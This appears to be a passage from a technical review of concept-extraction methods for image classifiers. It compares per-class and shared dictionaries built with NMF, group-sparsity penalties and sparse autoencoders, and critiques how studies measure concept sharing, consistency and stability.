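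One could instead group each concept's weights over all the classes, with the penalty λ Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖, where uⱼ is a full column of the stacked codes. The table compares the two penalties on the toy examples, with λ = 1, one image per class and unit-length concept vectors. In the six-class example, the dictionary can hold six vectors.

| Group of weights | Three classes: parts / class vectors | Six classes: parts / class vectors |
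|---|---|---|
| One concept in one class | 6 / 4.24 | 12 / 8.49 |
| One concept in all classes | 4.24 / 4.24 | 6.93 / 8.49 |

The dataset-wide penalty gives a tie in the three-class example and is lower for the parts in the six-class one. Once two classes use a part with weight 1, a third class adds √3 − √2, or about 0.32, to the penalty, compared with 1 under the class-by-class version. The dataset-wide version therefore encourages classes to reuse concepts, but it doesn't give each class a short list. Combining the two penalties might achieve both reuse and short lists.

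Researchers already use penalties of both kinds outside neural networks. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Based on Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) describes a dataset-wide version that selects materials for all pixels of an image at once, and calls for more research on how best to form smaller groups. *MahNMF* (2012) adds group penalties to both factors of an NMF variant. *Robust Matrix Factorization with Grouping Effect* (2021) reports that another 2012 study used them in NMF for predefined groups whose members share a sparsity pattern. Class labels would be an easy way to define such groups.

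No published study seems to have applied the class-by-class penalty to network activations. *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks* mentions group sparsity as a possible addition, but its objective uses squared norms. A penalty of λ‖u‖² only divides the weights by 1 + λ, so it never makes them exactly zero.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) uses a simpler method to get short lists. In its experiments with ConceptSHAP, an earlier method that finds concepts without using classes, it starts with one set of 100 vectors for all classes. It then scores them for each class with Shapley values, which average a concept's effect over the possible sets of other concepts, and keeps the top few. This selection can't correct a dictionary whose vectors already represent classes.

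### Small shared dictionaries find categories

The coupled factorisation in *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks* covers all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs whose classes are grouped into 20 superclasses. Saini and Papalexakis develop the method further in *Multi-aspect Matrix Factorization based Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They use one set of codes to reconstruct the pixels of the images and the activations of several layers, so each concept has a vector for each layer and an average pattern of pixels. Schwalbe notes that including pixels and single neurons makes the optimisation use much more memory.

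They fitted 20 concepts to a ResNet-18 with about 74% accuracy. For each concept, they listed the classes and images with the highest weights, then used the most active superclass as a provisional name. The factorisation had no access to the superclass labels. The concepts group related classes, so the joint fit produced some sharing. But a list of a concept's three or four most active classes will always show several classes, even if one accounts for nearly all the weight. The superclass names also suggest that classes share broad categories more than parts such as wheels or ears.

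The vectors for different concepts overlapped less in deeper layers. Saini and Papalexakis interpret this as neurons responding more to images within a single superclass, and they also report similar results for VGG-11. A joint factorisation of an earlier layer may therefore find more features shared across categories.

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) also used 20 concepts on CIFAR-100, although it trained them together with the classifier. It reports that many of the concepts align with superclasses, including "large carnivores", "aquatic animals" and "flowers", and that one groups objects on a white background. A dictionary of 20 vectors has just enough room for one per superclass, so we would expect many of them to align with superclasses.

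In a task from the same study that is closer to the parts-and-pairs case, a model predicts the sum of two handwritten digits. Each class is a sum, and most digits contribute to many sums. The learned concepts correspond to digits, so they are reusable parts. However, the images with the highest scores for the "9" concept consistently contain two nines, so they all belong to class 18. Someone who looked only at these images might conclude that the concept belongs to one class, so measuring sharing requires looking at the weights across all classes.

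### The Shared Concept Extractor

Kamakshi and Krishnan (2024), in *SCE*, looked for concepts that related classes share in image classifiers trained on ImageNet. According to the summary of the underlying thesis in NITC's *To Prospective PhD candidates*, the first method, PACE, extracted concepts for each class separately, but gorillas and chimpanzees have many characteristics in common. The Shared Concept Extractor was designed to show whether the network also treats such classes as having shared characteristics.

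The method uses incremental NMF, which processes the data in pieces to save memory. This is possible because the multiplicative update for V described earlier needs the codes and activations only through AᵀU and UᵀU, which are both sums over activations. The method can therefore process a batch, add its contribution to the two sums and discard the batch. With 2,048 channels and 1,000 concepts, the sums contain about three million numbers, while the last ResNet50 grids for the whole ImageNet training set contain about 129 billion. One drawback is that the contributions of earlier batches rely on codes computed with an older version of V.

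After fitting the concepts, Kamakshi and Krishnan estimate how relevant each one is to the prediction and how much it encodes colour, texture and shape. They report that different network architectures use both genuine and spurious concepts to group related classes and to tell them apart. A shared concept can easily be spurious. If photographs of gorillas and chimpanzees both tend to contain dense foliage, a joint fit might find a common foliage concept. Separate fits could each find a foliage concept too, but the shared vector would show directly that the same background affects both classes.

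Starting with related classes is sensible because they are the most likely to share parts and to be confused with each other, but it is a weaker test of whether one dictionary can serve all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The share of each concept's weight that goes to each class would be more informative about this than examples of shared concepts.

### Dataset-wide concepts without NMF

Kim, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose the Model*, fit one dictionary to all of ImageNet, but they use clustering instead of NMF. From each of the 50,000 validation images, they take the activation at one randomly chosen grid position of a ResNet50 layer. Positions that contribute more to the network's output are more likely to be chosen. They argue that with uniform sampling, backgrounds such as sky would crowd out details such as beaks.

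Bisecting k-means then splits the activations into two clusters and keeps splitting clusters until it reaches the chosen number. Each cluster's centre becomes a concept vector. Kim and colleagues encode each activation with the lasso, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on the absolute size of each weight. They use activations from before the rectifier, so the weights and vectors can be negative.

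Their other contribution, Generalized Integrated Gradients, traces how concepts in one layer affect concepts in a later one. It scales the reconstructed activations from zero to full strength, averages the gradient of the later concept with respect to each earlier concept's weight, and multiplies this average by the weight to get the earlier concept's contribution. Treating a class as the final concept produces a graph that runs from early layers to the prediction.

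One graph compares two bird classes, house finch and junco, which share concepts that the researchers call "bird chest" and "round head". The strongest example of "round head" is a girl's head, which suggests the concept extends well beyond birds. These selected examples illustrate well what a shared dictionary can reveal, but Kim and colleagues don't count how many classes use each concept.

Such a count matters because the dictionary is large. It has eight times as many vectors as the layer has channels, or 16,384 for a layer with 2,048 channels. The 50,000 activations therefore average about three per cluster. Each class supplies only 50 activations, and there are about 16 vectors per class. Many clusters could therefore each belong to a single class.

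Kim and colleagues also ran concept insertion and deletion tests. Their clustering generally did better than dictionary learning and a sparse autoencoder across the network's blocks. The sparse autoencoder did better in the later layers, though they found its concepts there less convincing when they looked at the examples. All three methods used dataset-wide dictionaries, so the comparison doesn't show whether a shared dictionary is better than separate ones for each class. The tests of links between layers used five target concepts in each of 20 images and compared the method only with a random order.

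### Other ways to get shared concepts

*Beyond Heatmaps* does use NMF, to find concepts that all the images in a dataset can reuse. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) then classifies each image from a graph of its concepts. To choose the number of concepts, it tries every k from 6 to 16 and takes the highest value of

Score(k) = (1/k) Σᵢ Dᵢ − λPₖ

Among the 10% of patches where concept i is most active, Dᵢ is the share that come from its dominant class. Pₖ penalises uneven coverage of the classes by concepts with a Dᵢ of at least 0.6, and λ is 1. This score works against sharing. In the six-class example, each part serves three classes equally and would have a D of about 0.33, while each class vector would have a D of 1. If six concepts produced the class vectors, they would score better than the four parts. The score may suit a classifier, but it's a poor criterion for finding common parts.

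Another approach is to decide in advance which classes share a concept. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026), a method for detecting both familiar and unfamiliar objects, uses a language model to list attributes that known classes have in common. Labels then specify which classes have each attribute, and additional learned vectors cover what the named attributes miss. This ensures sharing between the labelled classes, but the attributes the language model lists for both buses and fire engines may differ from what the network uses.

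*Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* starts with concepts from a language model and example images, then merges those with similar activation patterns. Classes can share some concepts and keep others to themselves. A matrix factorisation could have the same structure:

A_c ≈ U_c Vᵀ + W_c V_cᵀ

where V contains the shared concepts, V_c contains those specific to class c, and W_c holds the weights on the latter. There is a precedent in text analysis. Kim, Choo and colleagues, in *Simultaneous Discovery of Common and Discriminative Topics via Joint Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, look for topics that collections of documents have in common and topics that set them apart. But if the class-specific dictionaries are large, the factorisation could put everything in them and leave V almost unused.

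*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar split between shared and private dictionaries, but the private ones belong to different networks. *SharedSAE* (2026) also uses "shared dictionary" to mean one shared across several language models. We can't infer from either result how far the classes of one network share concepts.

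No published study seems to compare joint NMF with separate fits on the same classifier while measuring both the number of concepts per image and the number of classes per concept. The claim that joint NMF remedies dense, unshared concepts is therefore supported only by the mathematics and by selected examples.

### The costs of fitting every class together

A joint fit adds up squared errors over all activations, so large classes have more influence on the dictionary. Suppose one more concept vector could lower the squared error either by 1 on each of 10 images from a rare class or by 0.02 on each of 1,000 images from a common one. The total reductions are 10 and 20, so the joint fit uses the vector for the common class, even though each image improves only slightly.

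Dividing each class's error by its number of activations, n_c, fixes this imbalance:

Σ_c (1/n_c) ‖A_c − U_c Vᵀ‖²

The rare class's improvement now counts as 1 and the common class's as 0.02. However, a concept vector can then represent only a handful of unusual images. Also, classes with larger activations still have more influence, unless one divides by the total squared size of A_c instead.

The group penalty has a similar bias. If every image in a class uses a concept equally, the length of b grows with √n_c. A class with four times as many images therefore has a column twice as long and can keep a concept that a smaller class loses. Multiplying λ by √n_c for each class corrects this when the errors are unweighted.

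A joint dictionary can lose details that occur in only one class, even when the classes are the same size. Preserving these details remains the main advantage of separate dictionaries, and a joint dictionary has to be larger to do the same.

It is hard to say how much larger. FACE's choice of 25 concepts came from fits to single classes, and even there Bhusal and colleagues found mild fluctuations in insertion and deletion scores beyond 25 concepts for a few classes, such as "garbage truck" and "tench". Shared dictionaries vary greatly in size, partly because they serve different purposes. The table includes the NMF dictionary that Schrodi and colleagues use for their selective bottleneck, with FACE's separate fits for comparison.

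| Dictionary | Concepts | Classes | Concepts per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled NMF on CIFAR-100 | 20 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Selective bottleneck on ImageNet | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| Dataset-wide clustering, layer with 2,048 channels | 16,384 | 1,000 | 16.4 |
| FACE, separate fits on ImageNet | 250 | 10 | 25 |

With 0.2 concepts per class, classes have to share concepts, but these are likely to be broad categories. A dictionary with 16 per class can represent details, but it can also contain separate copies of the same concept, such as a wheel. The total reconstruction error is not enough to choose the number of concepts, k, because the best achievable error never rises as k grows. It would be better to increase k while tracking the error on new images from the worst-reconstructed class and the number of classes that use each concept. If that error stops falling before the number of classes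 per concept drops close to one, a joint dictionary can keep the details and still share them over some range of k.

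## Do sparse autoencoders supply a better shared dictionary?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) addresses both dense codes and missing sharing. Researchers limit how many concept vectors can represent each activation, and they usually train the SAE on activations from every class, so all classes share one dictionary. The dictionary can also be much larger than in a typical NMF, which leaves room for details relevant to only a few classes.

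### From activation to code and back

The idea is older than its current popularity. *ESSI* (2026) traces it to a 2006 paper by Ranzato and colleagues. An SAE is a small network with two halves, an encoder that computes the code and a decoder that rebuilds the activation. For an activation a and a dictionary V of k concept vectors, the common TopK version works as follows:

1. The encoder multiplies a by a matrix W, which has one row per concept. This gives k scores.
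2. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero.
3. TopK, as in the selective bottleneck, keeps only the K largest. The result is the code u.
4. The decoder adds up the concept vectors with these weights, which gives the reconstruction â = Vu.

Training adjusts W and V together by gradient descent to minimise the average of ‖a − â‖². Some SAEs, including the one that De Santis and colleagues use, replace step 3 with the earlier sparsity penalty, λ Σ uᵢ, which is added to the loss. A cluttered image can then use more concepts than a simple one, whereas TopK allows the same number for both.

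We can illustrate the steps with the concept vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) from the earlier NMF example and a third, (0, 0, 1). Suppose the encoder's rows are (0, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The activation (4, 2, 0.1) gets the scores 2, 2 and 0.1. With K = 2, the code is (2, 2, 0) and the reconstruction is (4, 2, 0), with a squared error of 0.01.

NMF must solve an optimisation problem to encode each new activation. An SAE needs only one matrix product, but its code is less accurate. For the activation (2, 3, 0), this encoder's scores are 3, −1 and 0, so the code is (3, 0, 0) and the squared error is 1. NMF's best code for the same activation uses a weight of 2.5 and has a squared error of 0.5.

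An SAE gives its concepts non-negative weights, but the concept vectors can usually have negative entries. This lets SAEs work on transformer layers, whose activations can be negative and so rule out plain NMF, but it also lets concepts cancel each other.

The number of vectors in the dictionary can overstate its real size, because training often leaves "dead" concepts that no activation uses. De Santis and colleagues remove these and the nearly dead ones, as long as the recovered loss falls by no more than about 1%. If L is the classifier's prediction loss, the recovered loss is

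1 − (L(â) − L(a)) / (L(0) − L(a))

The score is 1 if the network predicts as well from the reconstructions as from the original activations, and 0 if it predicts no better than from blank ones. Unlike reconstruction error, the score depends on the rest of the network.

### A limit per patch is not a limit per image

In *FaCT*, the SAE for the last block of a ResNet-50 has 16,384 concepts, and each grid position can use up to 16 of them. As with DINOv2's tokens, different positions can use different concepts, so one image can use up to 784 on the usual 7 × 7 grid. In the block before, each position can use up to 32 concepts and the grid has 14 × 14 positions, so an image can use up to 6,272.

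The list for a class can be even longer. Suppose each of 50 bus photographs uses 100 concepts. If 60 of these appear in every photograph and the other 40 in each photograph appear in no other bus photograph, the class uses 60 + 50 × 40 = 2,060 concepts.

*FaCT* counted the concepts active in each image. Accuracy rose with the number of active concepts, and earlier layers needed more of them for the same accuracy. However, far fewer concepts were enough to cover 80% of the positive contributions to a class score. An SAE can therefore explain one class with a fairly short list of concepts even when many are active in the image, but this still requires ranking the concepts by their contribution.

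### Class scores that add up

To get this ranking, *FaCT* makes the dictionary part of the network. At a chosen layer, an SAE replaces the activations with their reconstruction. The later layers receive only this reconstruction, so anything the dictionary misses can't affect the prediction.

The network itself is also unusual. A unit in an ordinary layer computes max(w·x + b, 0), where b is a constant called the bias. A B-cos unit has no bias, scales its weights to length one (written ŵ) and multiplies the result by a power of a cosine:

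(ŵ·x) · |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1)

The cosine is large when the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights, and B sets how strongly the cosine affects the output. Suppose B = 2, ŵ = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4). The dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. This equals 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 4, so for this input the unit computes a weighted sum with no constant. A stack of such layers also computes a weighted sum for any given input, because multiplying the layers' weight matrices together gives a single matrix.

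The SAE has to preserve this property, which is why its encoder and decoder have no biases. ReLU and TopK only multiply each score by 1 or 0. The score for class c, often called a logit, is then exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions:

logit_c = Σⱼ Σ_q w̃_cqj u_qj

Here u_qj is the weight of concept j at grid position q, and w̃_cqj is the effective weight that the later layers give it. Each concept's activation is likewise a sum of pixel contributions, which gives an exact heat map. In the paper's main example, several classes use a late-layer "wheel" concept. An early-layer "yellow" concept contributes 4.3% of the "school bus" logit, and an early-layer "curve" concept contributes 2.9% of the wheel concept's activation.

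We can't infer from an exact sum of contributions what would happen without a concept, because the effective weights depend on the input. In the example above, the second input contributes 0, but setting it to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3. So we still need to check contributions with a deletion test.

The researchers deleted concepts in order of their contributions on 50 ImageNet classes with eight images each. This lowered the top logit and the accuracy faster than ordering the concepts by gradients or Sobol indices, especially in early layers. However, the Sobol indices were at a disadvantage because the researchers estimated them from only four random designs, while CRAFT uses 32. With thousands of concepts, even four designs took over 32,000 forward passes per image.

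The test also found a few "always-on" concepts in early layers that were active in every sample. Deleting them sharply reduced accuracy. The researchers suspect that these concepts represent the average activation, and their ranking still did best when they protected them from deletion. All classes share the always-on concepts, which are therefore probably of little use for telling classes apart.

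Adding the SAE reduced accuracy relative to the original B-cos networks. The drop was less than 3% on ImageNet at every layer tested in B-cos versions of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer, and less than 1% on 200 bird species. Processing 50,000 images with DenseNet-121 took at most 112 seconds with the SAE, up from 104 without it. Someone who wants to explain an ordinary ResNet-50 would first have to replace it with a B-cos network, whereas CRAFT can be applied to the ordinary network directly.

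### How far do classes share these concepts?

The studies of joint factorisation mostly gave examples of shared concepts. *FaCT* also measures how widely each concept is shared. If p_c is the fraction of a concept's total activation that comes from class c, its entropy is

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

A concept's entropy H is 0 if it is active in only one class and log 1,000, or about 6.9, if it is equally active in all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of classes, so an entropy of 0.69 corresponds to a concept that is equally active in two classes.

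Even in the last blocks, the entropies varied widely. A "fox head" concept was active in only two classes, while "animal eyes", "fur" and "white shirt" were active in many. In DenseNet-121, an earlier block had a larger share of high-entropy concepts, as we would expect from the work on neural collapse. The measure records the classes in which a concept is active but not the class scores it affects, so "white shirt" could be active in hundreds of classes and affect the scores of only a few.

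A shared dictionary is most obviously useful for explaining mistakes. When DenseNet-121 classified a basketball photograph as volleyball, the researchers compared the top 12 concepts for each logit. Four of the six concepts they show contributed to both logits: the ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. Of the other two, one contributed only to volleyball and one only to basketball.

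The four common concepts explain why both classes scored high, but not why volleyball scored higher. That depends on the difference between each concept's contributions to the two logits, as in Visser and colleagues' contrastive ranking. The researchers instead report each contribution as a percentage of the positive total for its logit. If volleyball's positive total is larger, a concept that supplies 5% of each total still adds more to volleyball's logit.

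The two concepts that did separate the classes may not explain much either. An automatic method suggested three names for each concept, and the researchers chose the best ones, "volleyball" and "basketball". These names could be too broad, but they suggest that even a shared dictionary can contain concepts close to class labels.

### The C²-score

To compare dictionaries, the researchers introduced the C²-score, which measures whether a concept responds to similar things in different images. For each image, they use the concept's heat map to take a weighted average of DINOv2's features, which gives a vector e. The concept's consistency is then

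Σ_(I≠J) S_I S_J cos(e_I, e_J)

where S_I is the share of the concept's total activation that comes from image I. A wheel concept should score high even if the wheels belong to buses, tractors and bicycles.

CRAFT's concepts would have an unfair advantage on this measure, because each one is evaluated only on images from its own class. Random patches from two bus photographs look more alike than random patches from a bus photograph and a beagle photograph. The C²-score therefore subtracts the consistency of a "random concept", which highlights random areas. This baseline was 0.0005 across all of ImageNet but averaged 0.4008 within single classes. A class-specific concept with a consistency of 0.60 would score about 0.20, while a shared concept with a consistency of 0.37 would score about 0.37.

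On the last block of ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37 on average, compared with 0.09 for the individual channels of the B-cos network. They were also more consistent than CRAFT's.

Subtracting the random baseline removes one bias but introduces another. Consistency can't exceed 1, so a perfect CRAFT concept scores only about 0.60, while a perfect shared concept scores about 1. A shared dictionary can also contain concepts that respond to a single class, and their baseline is still close to zero. A concept that highlighted random areas of school bus photographs and nothing else would score about 0.40, above FaCT's average. Computing the random baseline on the same images that activate each concept would treat class-specific concepts equally, whichever method found them.

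### What did people think of the concepts?

The user study for *FaCT* had 38 volunteers. The researchers randomly chose 100 early and 100 late concepts from DenseNet-121, along with 30 early and 30 late channels of the B-cos network. For each concept or channel, participants saw the ten images that activated it most strongly, usually with heat maps, and rated its interpretability from 1 to 5. To test the heat maps, the researchers also made a version of each concept without them, and no participant saw both versions. The 460 questions were divided among ten groups, so about four people answered each one.

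Participants rated the concepts as much more interpretable than the channels, in both early and late layers. Heat maps helped most with early-layer concepts, raising their ratings by about 0.5 on average. They raised the rating of one concept, which represented curves, by 2.5. But the plotted results cover only concepts with an average rating of 2.5 or less without heat maps. Some of these probably got low ratings by chance, so a second group would probably rate them higher even without heat maps.

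The ratings also give the C²-score some support. For late-layer concepts, every participant's ranking correlated positively with the C²-score's ranking, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of the 38 participants. The study didn't include CRAFT, and participants didn't have to find the concept behind a prediction. It shows that people find the concepts easier to interpret than raw channels, but it doesn't test whether sharing helps.

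### One dictionary for several datasets

An earlier method, *Discover-then-Name*, went further by sharing one dictionary across datasets. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP's activations for about three million captioned web images, without class labels. For the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, this gave 8,192 concepts. They named each concept automatically and kept the dictionary fixed. Then, for each of four datasets, they trained a separate linear classifier on the codes. The table compares the accuracy of these classifiers with that of a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's activations.

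| CLIP version | Classifier | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Linear probe | 73.3% | 53.4% | 88.7% | 70.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Discover-then-Name | 72.9% | 53.5% | 87.6% | 67.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | Linear probe | 80.2% | 55.1% | 96.2% | 83.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Discover-then-Name | 79.5% | 55.1% | 96.0% | 82.1% |

So one set of concepts can serve more than a thousand classes with little loss of accuracy. Here CLIP produces one pooled activation per image, so the sparsity penalty applies to the whole image instead of to each patch.

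Rao and colleagues also measured the average number of concepts needed to reach 90% of an image's logit. Across many settings, accuracy fell as this number fell, but they report that models needing very few concepts lost only a little accuracy. The accuracies in the table may not come from those sparse models, because the researchers selected the classifiers for accuracy. For ResNet-50, they chose the SAE with the weakest sparsity penalty of the five they tried.

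Counting the concepts needed to reach 90% of a logit can also make an explanation look too short if some contributions are negative. Suppose three concepts contribute 6, 4 and −5, for a logit of 5. The first alone exceeds 90% of that, although the other two also matter. De Santis and colleagues count contributing concepts using absolute values, so their count would include all three.

Rao and colleagues used photographs of birds for a better test of whether the key concepts are easy to find. In the training set, landbirds always appear on land and waterbirds on water, so a classifier can rely on the background. The test set breaks this link. They trained a classifier with only five concepts per class and sorted the concepts by hand into those about birds, such as "sparrow" and "gull", and others, such as "forest" and "beach".

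| Concepts kept | All images | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 82.8% | 71.3% | 57.5% |
| Bird concepts only | 89.4% | 86.6% | 71.3% |
| Other concepts only | 60.8% | 28.5% | 28.8% |

With a list this short, a person could spot the misleading background concepts and remove them. The experiment didn't include a dense or class-specific dictionary, so one of those might have worked too.

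Rao and colleagues say that the dictionary lacks very specific concepts, such as the body parts of birds, and attribute this to the size and nature of the training images. By contrast, *FaCT* reports that SAEs trained on bird photographs learned concepts for beaks, legs and tails that several species share. A dictionary can therefore serve many classes and still include such parts, but it needs enough relevant examples.

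### A "sparse" decomposition with hundreds of concepts

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, use an SAE only to discover candidate concepts. They train one for each dataset and collect the 20 images that most strongly activate each of its concepts. Language models describe these images, suggest concept names and discard those that seem irrelevant or hard to see. The text embeddings of the remaining names, in CLIP's common space, are the candidates for the final dictionary. A greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the candidate that most improves the reconstruction of the images, excluding any that is a weighted sum of those already chosen.

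Orthogonal matching pursuit encodes each image. It picks the concept that best matches the unexplained part of the activation, refits the weights of all the concepts picked so far, and repeats until it has picked a set number. A linear classifier then predicts the class from the reconstruction alone. Its accuracy averaged 86.97% over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear probe.

But the method isn't sparse in practice. Gong and colleagues chose the number of non-zero weights by searching values from 650 upwards. Their default version of CLIP has a 768-dimensional embedding space, so a dictionary of linearly independent vectors can contain at most 768 concepts. An image therefore uses at least about 85% of the concepts, which is denser than the ResNet50 codes from NMF. The classifier's weights aren't sparse either.

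This also makes the high accuracy less informative, because Schrodi and colleagues showed with random vectors that a classifier using this many concepts can do well whatever the concepts mean. Near-complete reconstruction would also explain why the method's accuracy on classes without training examples (69.73%) is almost identical to CLIP's (69.69%).

The method doesn't seem to need so many concepts. In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the bird dataset, accuracy almost levelled off with a dictionary of 300 concepts and was reasonable with 50. Results for all 11 datasets at that size would be better evidence for a short, shared list.

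### What do the comparisons isolate?

The comparison between FaCT and CRAFT comes closest to testing shared dictionaries against separate ones. The total number of concepts is similar, with 16,000 for CRAFT (16 for each of 1,000 classes) and 16,384 for FaCT. But the setups differ in other ways. CRAFT used a standard ResNet-50 and FaCT a B-cos one. CRAFT's NMF put no limit on the number of concepts per activation, while FaCT's SAE allowed at most 16. The heat maps also differed, which affects the C²-score because it is calculated from them. A blurred map includes more of the background, which can make a good concept look inconsistent.

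| Comparison | Sharing | Limit on concepts | Dictionary size | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaCT and CRAFT | Differs | Differs | Similar in total | Differs |
| FaCT and B-cos channels | Same | Differs | Differs | Same apart from the SAE |
| Discover-then-Name and linear probe | Same | Differs | Differs | Same |

The comparison with B-cos channels is better controlled, but all classes already share a network's channels, so sharing can't explain the rise in the C²-score from 0.09 to 0.37. The rise must come from the other changes, such as the larger dictionary and the sparse codes, or from the score's bias towards concepts that respond to a single class.

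None of the three papers compares class-specific and shared dictionaries of equal size and sparsity on the same network. De Santis and colleagues argue for comparing bottleneck models at matched sparsity, because a model that uses more concepts can carry more information that the concepts' names don't convey. The same principle should apply to shared dictionaries.

A controlled comparison could train 1,000 separate SAEs with 16 concepts each and one shared SAE with 16,000, using the same activations and allowing four concepts per patch. A lower reconstruction error for the shared SAE wouldn't prove that classes share concepts, because a dictionary this large could still contain separate wheel concepts for different classes, as with joint NMF. Shrinking the shared dictionary until its error matches that of the separate ones would be more informative. If 4,000 shared vectors did as well as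 16,000 separate ones, and many classes used them, as measured by their entropies, that would be good evidence that the separate dictionaries had learned the same concepts repeatedly.

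## Are the entries of a shared dictionary reproducible and complete concepts?

One training run of a dictionary might produce a single wheel vector that 40 classes use, while another produces eight wheel vectors that five classes each use. The two dictionaries would suggest very different amounts of sharing in the same network. The number of classes that use a concept is therefore informative only if retraining the dictionary gives roughly the same concept and a single vector captures all of it.

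### When do the activations determine the dictionary?

As with plain factorisation, reconstruction error alone doesn't determine an SAE's dictionary. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* notes that small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or initialisation give very different dictionaries with similar errors.

Strict sparsity can remove this ambiguity. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, rederive a classic result on when the activations fix the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its vectors. The conditions are:

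1. Each activation is an exact weighted sum of at most s concept vectors.
2. Any 2s vectors in the dictionary are linearly independent.
3. Every combination of s concepts can occur, with weights that vary freely.

The number 2s arises because two codes for the same activation, each using at most s concepts, together use at most 2s concepts. The vectors for these concepts are linearly independent, so the two codes must be equal. Each activation therefore has at most one code that uses s or fewer concepts, even if the dictionary is overcomplete.

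The positions of the activations determine the concept vectors. With s = 2, activations that combine wheel and paint fill one plane, and those that combine wheel and ladder fill another. The two planes meet only along the wheel vector.

The third condition explains why the earlier three-image example had two exact solutions, the parts and the whole images. Each pair of parts occurred with only one set of weights. If we add the activation (1, 2, 0), we can still code it with two of the parts, but we would need all three whole images, with weights 1.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Separating a wheel from yellow paint requires data that contain them in different proportions.

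Real classes probably violate this condition, since few photographs combine a wheel with a beagle's ear. The theorem also assumes unlimited data without noise. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so if they fail, recovery is no longer guaranteed but may still be possible. The result is not evidence against sharing, because if the network builds its activations from shared parts and the conditions hold, the shared parts are the only sparse solution.

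Ordinary SAEs have no such guarantee, because their training doesn't enforce the second condition. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking the dictionary after training instead.

### Do separate training runs agree?

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues trained the same SAE four times on DINOv2's activations, changing only the random seed. They paired the vectors of two runs with the Hungarian algorithm and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. For TopK SAEs, this stability score was only about 0.5. They take this to mean that roughly half of the concepts recur and half are new, but pairs that are all moderately similar could give the same average.

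They argue that ordinary concept vectors are unstable because they can point anywhere, including where there are no activations. An archetypal SAE makes each concept vector a weighted average of real activations:

vⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ cᵢ, with wⱼᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wⱼᵢ = 1

Using every activation would require hundreds of millions of weights per concept, so the cᵢ are 32,000 cluster centres from K-means. A relaxed version adds a small learned correction to each vector.

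The table shows the results on DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts. R² is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains. Coherence is the highest cosine similarity between two vectors in the same dictionary, and the stable rank is roughly the number of directions the vectors spread over.

| Method | Stability | R² | Coherence | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% | 0.728 | 141.6 |
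| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% | 0.973 | 5.9 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% | 0.999 | 5.4 |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% | 0.999 | 6.7 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE is about as stable as the NMF variants and loses almost no reconstruction accuracy. However, all three stable methods have near-duplicate vectors and concentrate their vectors in a few directions. Crowded vectors are easier to match between runs, so some of the stability may reflect crowding instead of better concepts. In the published pseudocode, each concept vector starts as one of the cluster centres, so runs that reuse the same centres begin with the same dictionary, which may also contribute to the stability.

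A test with known objects gives better evidence that the constraint helps. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and gave each SAE as many concepts as the set had objects. Each object appears in many collages, so the ideal dictionary has one reusable vector per object. On DINOv2, the best single concept detected an object's presence with 94.5% accuracy for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81.4% for the TopK SAE. With 20 possible objects, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time.

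Another of their benchmarks is less useful for judging sharing. It finds the concept vector closest to each class's output weights and averages the similarities. A dictionary containing only the output weights of 1,000 classes would therefore get a perfect score, even though each vector, such as the one for "school bus", would represent a single class and not a concept that classes share. Fel and colleagues treat a high score as evidence that the dictionary contains directions the classifier uses. With 32,000 concepts on a ResNet, the relaxed version scored 0.62 and the TopK SAE 0.31.

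### Better codes during training

*Beyond SAEs* attributes much of the instability to the encoder, whose codes are less accurate than the best ones for the current dictionary. Training then adjusts the dictionary to fit inaccurate codes. The proposed method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), removes the encoder and repeats the following steps:

1. Find a non-negative code for each activation by minimising squared error plus a sparsity penalty, using an iterative algorithm.
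2. Keep the concepts with non-zero weights and refit those weights without the penalty, which undoes the shrinkage.
3. Hold the codes fixed and update the dictionary, with an added penalty when two very similar vectors are active together.

The first test of ConSDL used artificial activations with a known dictionary of 3,072 to 12,288 random vectors in 768 dimensions. About 60 vectors were active at a time. Any 120 random vectors in a space this large are almost certainly independent, so the independence condition holds. When all concepts were equally common, the TopK SAE's vectors had an average similarity to the true ones of 0.98 for the smallest dictionary and 0.18 for the largest. ConSDL recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those where some concepts were much rarer than others. The data therefore contained enough information to find the concepts, and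 the SAE's failure came from how it learned them.

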